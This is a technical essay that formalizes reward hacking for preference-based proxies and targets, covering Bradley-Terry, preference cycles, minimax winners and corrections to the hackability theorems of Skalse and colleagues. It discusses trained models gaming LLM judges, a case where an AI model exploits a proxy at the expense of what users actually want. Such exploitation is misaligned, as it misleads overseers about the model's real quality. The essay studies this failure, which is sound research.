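# Defining Reward Hacking When Proxy and Target Are Preference Relations over Policies

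## Policies, rewards and pairwise preferences

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system trained on a measure of success scores well on that measure but badly by the standard it stands for. The measure is the proxy, and the standard is the target. Developers train on a proxy because the target (what users want, or whether an essay is good) is too slow or too vague to check at every step. Most theory on the subject treats both as reward functions, which assign a number to every output. The usual formal definition calls a proxy hackable if some change in the system's behavior raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average target reward.

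Some training setups contain no such number. A developer can give a language model a prompt, two answers and judging instructions, and ask which answer is better, much as one would ask a human labeler; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the practice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model against such a judge. When the judge gave its verdicts without reasoning first, it came to favor the trained model, but a stronger "gold-standard" judge, also a model, did not. If people replaced the gold-standard judge, what would it mean for training to satisfy the training judge but not the people it stands in for?

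The meaning of reward hacking is fairly clear when a task has right answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics against judges that accept or reject one answer at a time. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, acceptance rose, but accuracy on held-out problems never gained more than 0.04. Acceptance and accuracy can each be measured for a single model, whereas a judge that only compares answers gives a number for a pair of models. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing their model's answers with GPT-4o's, which is a sensible way to get a curve, but a different opponent might not give a curve of the same shape.

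### Three responses, with numbers

A response is one complete output, such as an answer to a prompt or, in robotics, a trajectory of states and actions. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each response. For example, a language model with fixed weights is a policy. Real systems face many prompts, but a single prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, is enough for the definitions.

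A reward function r gives each response a number. The expected return of a policy is its average reward,

J(π) = π(a)r(a) + π(b)r(b) + π(c)r(c).

A preference function assigns each pair of responses (y, y') the probability P(y ≻ y') that the judge prefers y to y'. If the judge is a crowd, this is the probability that a randomly chosen member prefers y. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1, so P(y ≻ y) = ½. Subtracting ½ from every entry of P gives the margin matrix A = P − ½, whose entries change sign when the two responses swap.

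The numbers below are from an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), with the responses relabeled. Each cell shows the probability that the row's response beats the column's, with the margin in brackets.

| Response | Reward | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 1/2 (0) | 9/11 (+0.318) | 9/10 (+0.400) |
| b | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2/11 (−0.318) | 1/2 (0) | 2/3 (+0.167) |
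| c | 0 | 1/10 (−0.400) | 1/3 (−0.167) | 1/2 (0) |

To compare two policies with a preference function, draw one response from each and ask the judge. The first policy's win rate is

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y') = ½ + πᵀAπ',

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses.

Win rate and expected return can disagree, even on a table as orderly as this one. Let π give a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3, and let π' always give b. π has the higher expected return, about 0.73 against 0.69, but π' wins the head-to-head comparison with probability 2/11 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 50/99, just over half. Because π gives c twice as often as a, it comes out ahead only if the gap between a and b is more than twice the gap between b and c. The ratio is 2.17 for rewards but only 1.91 for preference margins. If training can reach any policy, both criteria pick the policy that always gives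 a. The disagreement matters when training can reach only some policies, which is the situation Munos and colleagues built the example for.

### Bradley-Terry, and why a reward cannot go in circles

The probabilities in the table follow from the rewards by the Bradley-Terry model, the standard link between the two:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap of zero into a probability of ½ and a very large gap into a probability near 1. The gap between a and b is ln 9 − ln 2 = ln 4.5, so the probability that a is preferred to b is σ(ln 4.5) = 4.5/5.5 = 9/11. Adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect comparisons, fit the reward function that makes those comparisons most likely under this model, and then train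 a policy to raise the fitted reward.

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of y beating y' are e^(r(y) − r(y')). The model's main restriction is therefore that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the table, a beats b at odds of 9 to 2 and b beats c at 2 to 1, so a must beat c at 9 to 1.

Suppose the judge usually prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. All three odds exceed 1, so their product does too. But under Bradley-Terry the three reward differences around the cycle sum to zero, so the product must be exactly 1 and no rewards fit. Replacing the logistic function with another curve does not help, because any rule under which the option with the higher reward is usually preferred would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues,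 2024) points out that this is impossible.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can represent the direction of a majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. With finitely many responses, no ties and no cycle, such a reward can be built one response at a time. Some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and in a finite set this would eventually revisit a response and complete a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the highest reward and is removed, and the process repeats with the rest.

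Matching the probabilities of preferences as well as their directions is a stricter requirement. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with probability 0.6, and a beats c with probability 0.55. There is no cycle, and rewards that rank a above b and b above c match every direction. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two probabilities imply odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for a over c, while a probability of 0.55 gives odds of only about 1.22.

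Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cyclic preference. If the three moves are responses and the judge always picks the winning move, then P(paper ≻ rock) = P(scissors ≻ paper) = P(rock ≻ scissors) = 1, and every margin between different moves is +½ or −½.

A Bradley-Terry reward can still be fitted to this judge, but the result isn't useful. Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data. If the data contain the three moves equally often, every average is ½, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model gives each response in a pair an even chance of winning. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than guessing in experiments on cyclic data. If half of the data are rock and a quarter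 each are paper and scissors, the averages become 0.625 for paper, 0.5 for rock and 0.375 for scissors. The fitted reward then ranks paper above scissors, even though the judge prefers scissors to paper, only because rock is more common in the data. A reward fitted to a cyclic judge therefore depends partly on which responses the developers sampled.

### Where cycles come from

One person can produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different features, which is the mechanism that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives for human intransitivity. Suppose a reader compares three summaries of the same article: a has no errors and 300 words, b has one error and 200 words, and c has two errors and 100 words. If the reader ignores a difference of one error and picks the shorter text, they prefer b to a and c to b. But they do care about a difference of two errors, so they prefer a to c.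 Their preferences form a cycle even though they apply the same rule throughout. Psychologists have disputed whether real people often behave like this since at least Amos Tversky's work of 1969, and how often measured preferences cycle is a separate, empirical question.

The other source needs no odd individuals at all. It is the paradox named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Munos and colleagues give a version in which three people score three responses, and each person prefers whichever response has the higher score:

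| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| c | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Three people rank options a, b and c from best to worst. Person 1 ranks them c, a, b, person 2 ranks them b, c, a, and person 3 ranks them a, b, c. Persons 1 and 3 prefer a to b, persons 2 and 3 prefer b to c, and persons 1 and 2 prefer c to a. A randomly chosen person therefore has a 2/3 probability of preferring a to b, and the same probability of preferring b to c or c to a. A reward function can represent each person's ranking, but no reward function can represent the group's majority preferences because they form a cycle.

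The scores in each row also add up to 15, so adding the three people's scores would give a three-way tie, which a constant reward can represent. The cycle appears because a vote records which response a person prefers but not by how much. If the target is really a sum of individual rewards, a reward can therefore still represent it, but this assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, which is doubtful.

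Liu, Long and colleagues study random populations in which each labeler has some chance of holding any possible ranking of the responses. They show that with at least three labelers, the probability of a preference cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. I would not read too much into this result in practice, because labelers who share a language and instructions agree far more than random rankings do, and a cycle among a few mediocre answers may never affect training.

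*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) explains intransitive choices by language models as the result of a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself. Earlier work had attributed these choices to noise around a single ordering. If the mixture explanation is right, replacing a panel of people with one model does not remove Condorcet's problem.

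### The minimax winner

With a reward function, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With a cyclic preference function, there may be no response that beats all the others, but there is still a policy that no other policy beats. A minimax winner is a policy π* with P(π* ≻ π') ≥ ½ for every policy π'. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues call it a von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), and Munos and colleagues obtain it as the Nash equilibrium of a game, where neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. Testing a candidate against each single response is enough, because its win rate against a mixed opponent is an average of its win rates against the responses in the mixture.

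In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax winner plays each move with probability 1/3. Any opponent then wins half the time, counting a tie as half a win. In the Bradley-Terry table, the minimax winner always gives *a*.

The proof that one always exists uses the antisymmetry of the margin matrix. In a game where two players each choose a policy, let the first receive πᵀAπ' and the second lose the same amount. The second player can copy any policy π the first chooses, and πᵀAπ = 0, so the first player cannot guarantee more than zero. By the same reasoning, the second player cannot guarantee holding the first below zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a finite game where players may randomize, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second can hold them. Both must therefore be zero, and a policy that achieves the first player's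 guarantee has a margin of at least zero against every opponent. Randomizing is essential because in rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing the same move loses to some other policy.

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which a beats b by margin u, b beats c by margin v, and c beats a by margin w. The minimax winner then gives a, b and c probabilities in the proportion v : w : u, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. (Against a, the policy's margin is proportional to −wu + uw = 0, and the margins against b and c cancel in the same way.) If the win probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the margins are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the minimax winner gives c two thirds of the time. It gives a only one sixth of the time, even though a beats b with probability 0.9.

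These weights change smoothly with the margins. Munos and colleagues contrast this with a reward fitted to a nearly balanced cycle, where the reward-maximizing policy switches abruptly from one response to another after a tiny shift in the population.

Dudík and colleagues note that if one response beats every other, it is the unique minimax winner. If no such response exists and there are no ties, the minimax winner is a mixture of at least three responses. A mixture of only two would lose more than half the time to an opponent who always gave whichever of the two beats the other.

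Swamy and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization searches for a minimax winner. Munos and colleagues' Nash learning from human feedback does too, but adds a penalty to the objective for moving away from the starting model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) lists several later methods that also treat pairwise preference as the payoff of a game and search for its equilibrium.

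## Hackability as defined for two reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimize, and began with the easier question of when optimizing it could make the outcome worse. They assumed nothing about the path training takes. Gradient descent tends to move toward policies with more proxy reward, but it can stall well short of the best one or jump to a new kind of behavior. In one example they mention, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. They therefore defined hackability only by whether the proxy and the target rank any two policies in opposite ways.

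### The definition

The setting is a Markov decision process without its reward function. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, probabilities for the starting state and for each move between states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A stationary policy chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Its visit counts F(π) record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and its expected return is

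J(π) = Σ r(s, a) F(π)(s, a),

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. With a single prompt and a single response to choose, the visit counts are just the probabilities of the responses.

Write J for the expected return under the target and J̃ for the expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a policy set Π and an environment, if Π contains policies π and π' with

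J̃(π) < J̃(π') and J(π) > J(π').

If Π contains no such policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Both inequalities are strict, so a change of policy that raises the proxy and leaves the target unchanged does not count. The definition is also symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, because a policy with a low proxy return and a high target return is usually no danger. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They worry about such policies when the behavior is simple, because training may find it early and developers may trust the proxy before the target return falls.

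Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they order its policies the same way. A reward is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same expected return. Equivalent rewards are unhackable with each other, and a trivial reward is unhackable with any other, because it never ranks one policy strictly above another. Unhackability is therefore not transitive. A constant reward is unhackable with both r and −r, but r and −r are hackable unless r is trivial.

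A useful proxy would lie somewhere between equivalent and trivial, and a natural candidate is a coarser version of the target. The proxy is a simplification of the target on Π if the following hold for all π and π' in Π:

- if J(π) < J(π'), then J̃(π) ≤ J̃(π');
- if J(π) = J(π'), then J̃(π) = J̃(π');
- for at least one pair, J̃(π) = J̃(π') although J(π) ≠ J(π').

A simplification turns some of the target's strict preferences into ties, reverses none of them, and keeps the target's existing ties. An unhackable proxy may also break those existing ties.

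### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function is a list of three numbers, one for each room in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. There are eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms the robot could clean.

| Target | Proxy | Result over the eight policies |
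|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | unhackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | unhackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | hackable |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen. A policy that beats another on this proxy earns at least one more point from the attic and bedroom. If it skips the kitchen and the other policy doesn't, it loses only one point under the target, so its target return is never lower than the other's. The proxy [1, 0, 0] leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen. It gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the target gives 1 and 2 for the same work.

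In the last two rows, the proxy counts rooms and ignores differences in how much they matter. With the target [1, 1.5, 2], any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so counting rooms never reverses the target's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy ranks those two rooms above it. Skalse and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a proxy can leave out details as long as together they do not outweigh any one detail it keeps.

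The safe cases depend on the robot having only eight policies. As an example worked out for this report, suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], this policy earns ½ and cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. Under the target [1, 1, 1], the coin toss still earns ½, but cleaning only the kitchen earns 1. The two rewards are now hackable because they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

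### Theorem 1: randomized policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy set contains an open set, any pair of reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in it.

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, whose actions may depend on everything that has happened so far. Such a policy can pick one of two plans at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the target and proxy are unhackable and neither is trivial.

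1. Some policy π⁺ is best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies with the highest target return and choose one with the highest proxy return among them. If any other policy had a higher proxy return, it would have a lower target return, and the rewards would be hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy π⁻ is worst under both.
2. Let π_λ follow π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise. Its target return is λJ(π⁺) + (1 − λ)J(π⁻), and the same formula holds for the proxy. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest.
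3. Any policy π therefore has the same target return as π_α for exactly one α, and the same proxy return as π_β for exactly one β. If α < β, let δ be halfway between them. Then J(π) < J(π_δ) but J̃(π) > J̃(π_δ), so the rewards are hackable. If α > β, both inequalities reverse and the rewards are again hackable.
4. So α = β for every policy. Each policy has one position between worst and best, both returns rise with that position, and the two rewards order all policies alike.

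The three responses in the earlier Bradley-Terry table, a, b and c, have target rewards of 2.20, 0.69 and 0. Suppose their proxy rewards are 2, 1 and 0, which put them in the same order. For the policy that always gives b, α is about 0.32 and β is 0.5. A policy that gives a with probability 0.41, halfway between these values, and c with probability 0.59 has a target return of 0.90 and a proxy return of 0.82. Always giving b has a target return of 0.69 and a proxy return of 1. Moving from the mixture to b therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the target return, even though both rewards rank the single responses in the same order.

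This argument does not apply directly to stationary policies, because averaging their action probabilities is different from mixing the policies. In a hallway, an agent following an even mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction at the start and keeps to it, but an agent using the averaged action probabilities picks again at every step.

For stationary policies, Skalse and colleagues work with visit counts instead. They show that the visit counts of an open set of policies also form an open set, so one can move a little in every direction from any point in it. Because J is linear in the visit counts, the points with equal target return form a flat surface (a hyperplane), as do those with equal proxy return. If the two hyperplanes through a point differ, some nearby point has a higher proxy return and a lower target return. Unhackable rewards must therefore share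 their hyperplanes, so two policies with equal return under one reward also have equal return under the other. Linearity extends this from the small region to the whole policy set.

Many restricted policy sets still contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show this for policies whose return is within some ε of the best and for nearly deterministic policies. The theorem also applies to policies kept close to a starting model, if that model gives every action nonzero probability.

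Two reward functions are equivalent if they order all policies the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates an earlier result that equivalent rewards can differ only by a positive scale factor, a term that shifts every policy's return equally, and a redistribution of reward among possible next states that keeps its expected value the same. With one prompt and finitely many responses, a non-trivial proxy equivalent to the target must have the form r̃ = kr + m, with k > 0.

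Some later work states the theorem in a stronger form than the proof supports. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that a proxy is unhackable if and only if one of the two rewards is constant. The abstract of the 2022 paper can be read this way, but the pair r and 2r is unhackable even when neither reward is constant.

### What Theorem 1 implies for real systems

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when the target is broad human values. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. They also warn that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not tell us whether the trained policy performs well or badly. Later definitions are looser.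 For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts one that compares the proxy's best policy with a reference policy.

The theorem also does not carry over directly to an actual language model. There are far more possible long responses than weights in any network, so a network cannot produce every probability distribution over them. The set of policies it can produce normally contains no open set in the theorem's sense.

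On an infinite policy set with no open subset, two reward functions may or may not be hackable. Suppose the target ranks policy A above B and B above C, while the proxy ties B with C and ranks both below A. Skalse and colleagues show that the proxy is a simplification of the target on the set containing A and every mixture of B and C. If the set also contains the mixtures of A and C, the rewards become hackable, because the proxy ranks a mixture of C with a little A above B, while the target ranks it below B.

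### Theorems 2 and 3: finite policy sets

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers any finite policy set that contains at least two policies with different visit counts, such as the set of all deterministic policies. As published, the theorem states that for every reward function r, there is then a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with r but not equivalent to it.

If r is trivial, any non-trivial reward will do. Otherwise, the proof gradually changes r into −r, which reverses every strict comparison. Expected returns change continuously, so a strict inequality must become a tie before it can reverse. With finitely many policies, some reward on the path is the first to turn a strict inequality into a tie. That reward reverses no strict comparison and is not equivalent to r. The path must avoid trivial rewards, since otherwise the first new tie might include all the policies.

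For example, suppose the only available policies are always giving a, always giving b and always giving c. Lowering the target reward of b from 0.69 to 0 gives a proxy that ranks a first and ties b with c. This proxy and the target are an unhackable pair. This guarantee may be of little use in a large policy set. If many policies have nearly equal returns, a tiny change to r produces the first tie, so the proxy is almost identical to the target.

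Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that the theorem needs another condition: the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. A non-trivial reward ranks one of the two policies above the other, so a second non-trivial reward either gives the same ranking or reverses it. The same is true of more than two policies on one line. If three policies give a with probability 0, ½ and 1, and otherwise give c, every non-trivial reward ranks them in order of that probability or in the reverse order, depending on whether r(a) is greater or less than r(c).

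The error in the original proof concerns the route from r to −r. When the visit counts lie on a line, the trivial rewards form a hyperplane that separates r from −r, so every route crosses it. Otherwise, the set of trivial rewards has at least two fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards, and the route can go around it, just as a person can walk around a pole in a room but not around a wall that divides the room. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard the omission as minor, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

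A simplification is harder to find than an unhackable partner because it has to keep the target's ties. Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists:

1. Sort the policies into classes with equal expected return under r.
2. In each class, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others. Let D' be the number of independent directions among all these differences.
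3. Let D be the dimension of the visit counts of the whole set. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if D' ≤ D − 2.

The test counts how many numbers are free to vary in the proxy. D numbers determine how a reward orders the set. Each independent direction that leaves the target r unchanged must also leave the proxy unchanged, which leaves one fewer number free. If only one remains, the proxy is a multiple of r, so it gives the same order, the reverse order or a complete tie. If at least two remain, there is a path from r to −r that keeps all of r's ties and avoids trivial rewards. The first reward on that path with a new tie is a simplification of r.

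D must be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the visit counts, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a plane. The 2022 paper defines D as the number of linearly independent vectors, which can be one too many. In a counterexample worked out here, three responses a, b and c have target rewards 1, 1 and 0. Their visit counts, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are linearly independent but lie in one plane. The tie between a and b gives D' = 1. With D = 3, the test wrongly predicts a non-trivial simplification. None exists, because the proxy must keep a and b tied, and tying c with them would make it trivial. With D = 2, the test gives the right answer.

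The same correction affects a corollary of Theorem 3, which says that a non-trivial simplification always exists if there are at least two policies and no ties. The corollary fails for two policies, and more generally when the visit counts lie on a line.

For the cleaning robot, D = 3 if each room is a separate choice to clean or skip. Under the target [1, 1, 1], the three policies that clean a single room are tied, and the differences between them span two dimensions, so D' is at least 2 and this target has no non-trivial simplification. The unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0] breaks some of these ties, for example by ranking the attic above the kitchen. The target [1, 1.5, 2] has no ties, so D' = 0, and [1, 1, 1] is one of its simplifications.

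Linearity also limits which orders of policies a reward function can produce. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orders of those policies. Any reward function that gives three of the policies the same return must also give that return to the fourth.

### Value inversions: from linearity to analyticity

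Bhamidipaty and colleagues studied agents that plan with a world model, an approximation of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Such an agent may find a policy that does well in the model but badly in reality. They call two such transition models exploitable if one policy is strictly better than another under the first model and strictly worse under the second. This definition has the same form as hackability, but the proof of Theorem 1 does not transfer, because changing the transition model, unlike changing the reward, changes the visit counts, and expected return is not linear in the transition probabilities.

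Bhamidipaty and colleagues have a more general theorem that covers both cases. Two value functions J₁ and J₂ have a value inversion if some policies π and π' satisfy J₁(π) > J₁(π') and J₂(π) < J₂(π'). They prove that if a policy set contains an open subset, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent value functions have a value inversion on it. Theorem 1 is the special case where the value functions come from two rewards in the same environment.

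The proof starts from the fact that expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. It is therefore analytic where all those probabilities are positive, so its values on a small open region determine it throughout that domain. If the gradients of the expected returns J₁ and J₂ at some policy are both nonzero and point in different directions, a small change to that policy can raise J₁ and lower J₂, which gives an inversion.

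The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the region. Analyticity then extends this to every policy whose action probabilities are all positive. Any two such policies with equal J₁ are connected by a path along which J₁ stays constant, and J₂ must stay constant along it too. J₂ is therefore an increasing function of J₁, so the two are equivalent. To show that the path exists, Bhamidipaty and colleagues go back to visit counts. Expected return is linear in visit counts, so the policies with equal J₁ form a flat slice through a convex region. They also use this linearity to show that the gradients are never zero at policies whose action probabilities are all positive.

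Theorem 2 has no counterpart for transition models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three policies whose visit counts never lie on one line. One policy earns a reward in both states, another in only one, and the third in neither. The three policies rank in the same order under every transition model, so any two models are equivalent. The route from r to −r is not available here because the sign of a transition probability cannot be reversed.

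### Sequences of policies, and what the proofs assume

The definition of hackability compares two policies, but training produces a long sequence of them. Skalse and colleagues considered restricting the definition to sequences along which the proxy always increases. They concluded that this would be equivalent to the original, because two policies that make the rewards hackable already form such a sequence.

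Conversely, suppose that each policy in the sequence π₀, π₁, …, πₙ has a higher proxy return than the one before, and that πₙ has a lower target return than π₀. By transitivity, πₙ also has a higher proxy return than π₀, so these two policies make the rewards hackable. At least one step in the sequence must also raise the proxy return and lower the target return, because if no step lowered the target return, then by transitivity πₙ could not rank below π₀ on the target. Both arguments require transitivity. If the proxy's preferences form a cycle, a sequence can improve on the proxy at every step and still return to its starting point.

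The definition of hackability needs only a strict comparison of two policies by the proxy and another by the target. The results about it need more:

| Result | What its proof uses |
|---|---|
| Pairs and sequences are interchangeable | a transitive order |
| Mixing argument for non-stationary policies | a complete transitive order; a number for each policy; linearity under mixing |
| Theorem 1 | a number for each policy; linearity in visit counts |
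| Theorem 2, corrected | a number for each policy that changes continuously with the reward; finitely many policies; a route from r to −r that avoids trivial rewards |
| Theorem 3 | everything in Theorem 2; a partition into equal-value classes; linearity in visit counts |
| Value-inversion theorem | a number for each policy; analyticity in action probabilities; linearity in visit counts, for nonzero gradients and connected sets of equal value |

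A reward function assigns each policy π a number J(π), so any two policies can be compared, their order is transitive, and policies with equal numbers form classes. J(π) is also linear because it is an average. A preference function assigns numbers to pairs of policies instead, so none of these properties is automatic.

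## Ways to compare two policies without a reward function

Hackability concerns pairs of policies that the proxy and the target rank in opposite orders. Defining it for preference functions therefore requires a rule for ranking policies. Of the five candidate rules, four use only the margin matrix A, and the fifth relies on a person to compare the two policies as wholes.

| Rule | π ranks above π' if | Complete? | Transitive? |
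|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate relation | πᵀAπ' > 0 | yes | not always |
| Fixed-opponent score | πᵀAμ > π'ᵀAμ, for a chosen policy μ | yes | yes |
| Worst-case score | the lowest P(π ≻ y) exceeds the lowest P(π' ≻ y) | yes | yes |
| Dominance order | P(π ≻ y) ≥ P(π' ≻ y) for every response y, with > for at least one | not always | yes |
| Direct judgement | the person prefers π | depends on the person | depends on the person |

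A rule is complete if it ranks or ties any two policies.

All four formulas rank policies by expected return when every margin is a difference in reward, so that A(y, y') = k(r(y) − r(y')) for some k > 0. Then πᵀAπ' = k(J(π) − J(π')), and the policy with the higher return wins. A policy's score against μ is ½ + k(J(π) − J(μ)), so the ranking is the same for every μ. The worst opponent is always the response with the highest reward, so the worst-case score also gives this ranking, as does dominance.

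Bradley-Terry margins are not additive in this way. The logistic curve flattens toward its ends, so for three responses with different rewards, the margin between the best and the worst is always less than the sum of the other two margins. The rules can therefore disagree, as they did for two policies from the earlier Bradley-Terry table. One policy always gives b. The other, m, gives a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. Policy m has the higher expected return but narrowly loses to the first policy head to head.

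### The win-rate relation

The most direct rule is to let the policies play each other and rank the winner higher. This relation is complete because either one policy wins or the two tie.

Transitivity can fail even when the responses themselves are in perfect order. Munos and colleagues show this with a version of the classic non-transitive dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the larger number. Each of three policies chooses evenly among three numbers:

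- π₁ chooses from 2, 4 and 9;
- π₂ chooses from 1, 6 and 8;
- π₃ chooses from 3, 5 and 7.

Suppose π₁ produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, π₂ produces 1, 6 or 8, and π₃ produces 3, 5 or 7, and the higher number wins. Comparing π₁ with π₂ gives nine equally likely pairs. The 9 wins all three of its pairs, and the 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, so π₁ wins five of the nine. Against π₃, π₂ also wins five, three with the 8 and two with the 6. Against π₁, π₃ wins five as well, two each with the 7 and the 5 and one with the 3. So π₁ beats π₂, π₂ beats π₃, and π₃ beats π₁, each with probability 5/9. If the numbers were rewards, all three policies would have an expected return of 5.

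The judge still has a favorite, because always giving 9 beats all three policies in the cycle. The cycle therefore matters only when we compare policies worse than the best policy, or when training cannot reach it.

Brandl and Brandt, two economists of voting, discuss a smaller example of the same effect, which they call the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. In Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, four responses are enough. With a best and d worst, the policies are:

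- p, which always gives c;
- q, which gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5;
- s, which gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

If the judge always picks the better response, p beats q 60% of the time, q beats s 52% of the time, and s beats p 60% of the time.

The cycle also occurs under Bradley-Terry, a less extreme model in which the judge sometimes picks the worse response. In an example calculated for this report, where a, b, c and d have rewards 15, 10, 5 and 0, the three win rates are 59.6%, 51.8% and 59.9%. So a judge whose every choice comes from a reward function can still have cyclic preferences over policies. Finding no cycles among single responses does not rule this out.

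Randomized policies are also unnecessary when there is more than one prompt. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gives a table of four bets whose prizes depend on which of four equally likely events occurs. The table below adapts his, replacing bets with policies, events with prompts, and thousands of dollars with response quality.

| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
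| π₁ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| π₂ | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| π₃ | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| π₄ | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

If the judge picks the better response on each prompt, π₁ beats π₂, π₂ beats π₃, π₃ beats π₄, and π₄ beats π₁, each on three of the four prompts. Every policy has an average quality of 8.5. A benchmark's overall win rate averages over prompts in the same way. Dudík and colleagues handle multiple prompts by treating each policy as a single option and building one large matrix that compares every pair of policies, so the formulas for a single prompt still apply.

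### Why win rate and return disagree

A win rate records how often a policy produces the preferred response, and a large improvement on one draw counts for little more than a moderate one. Suppose a safe policy always gives a response with reward 0. A risky policy gives a response with reward −3 with probability 0.6 and one with reward 10 with probability 0.4. The risky policy has the higher expected return, 2.2 against 0. Under Bradley-Terry, the safe policy beats it with probability

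0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) = 0.6 × 0.9526 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.572.

The safe response beats the response with reward −3 by a margin of 0.453 and loses to the one with reward 10 by 0.500. The second reward gap is more than three times as large as the first, but the margin is only about 10% larger, so the more frequent outcome determines which policy is preferred.

Dividing every reward by ten changes the returns to 0.22 and 0, so the ranking by return stays the same. But the safe policy now wins with probability 0.6 × σ(0.3) + 0.4 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.452, which is below one half. The smaller rewards describe a noisier judge, who ranks the responses in the same order but picks the worse one more often. Adding this kind of noise to every comparison can therefore change which of two policies wins.

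The example in which m loses to b has the same structure. Halving its rewards lowers the probability that b wins from 50.5% to 49.7%, and the win-rate relation then agrees with expected return.

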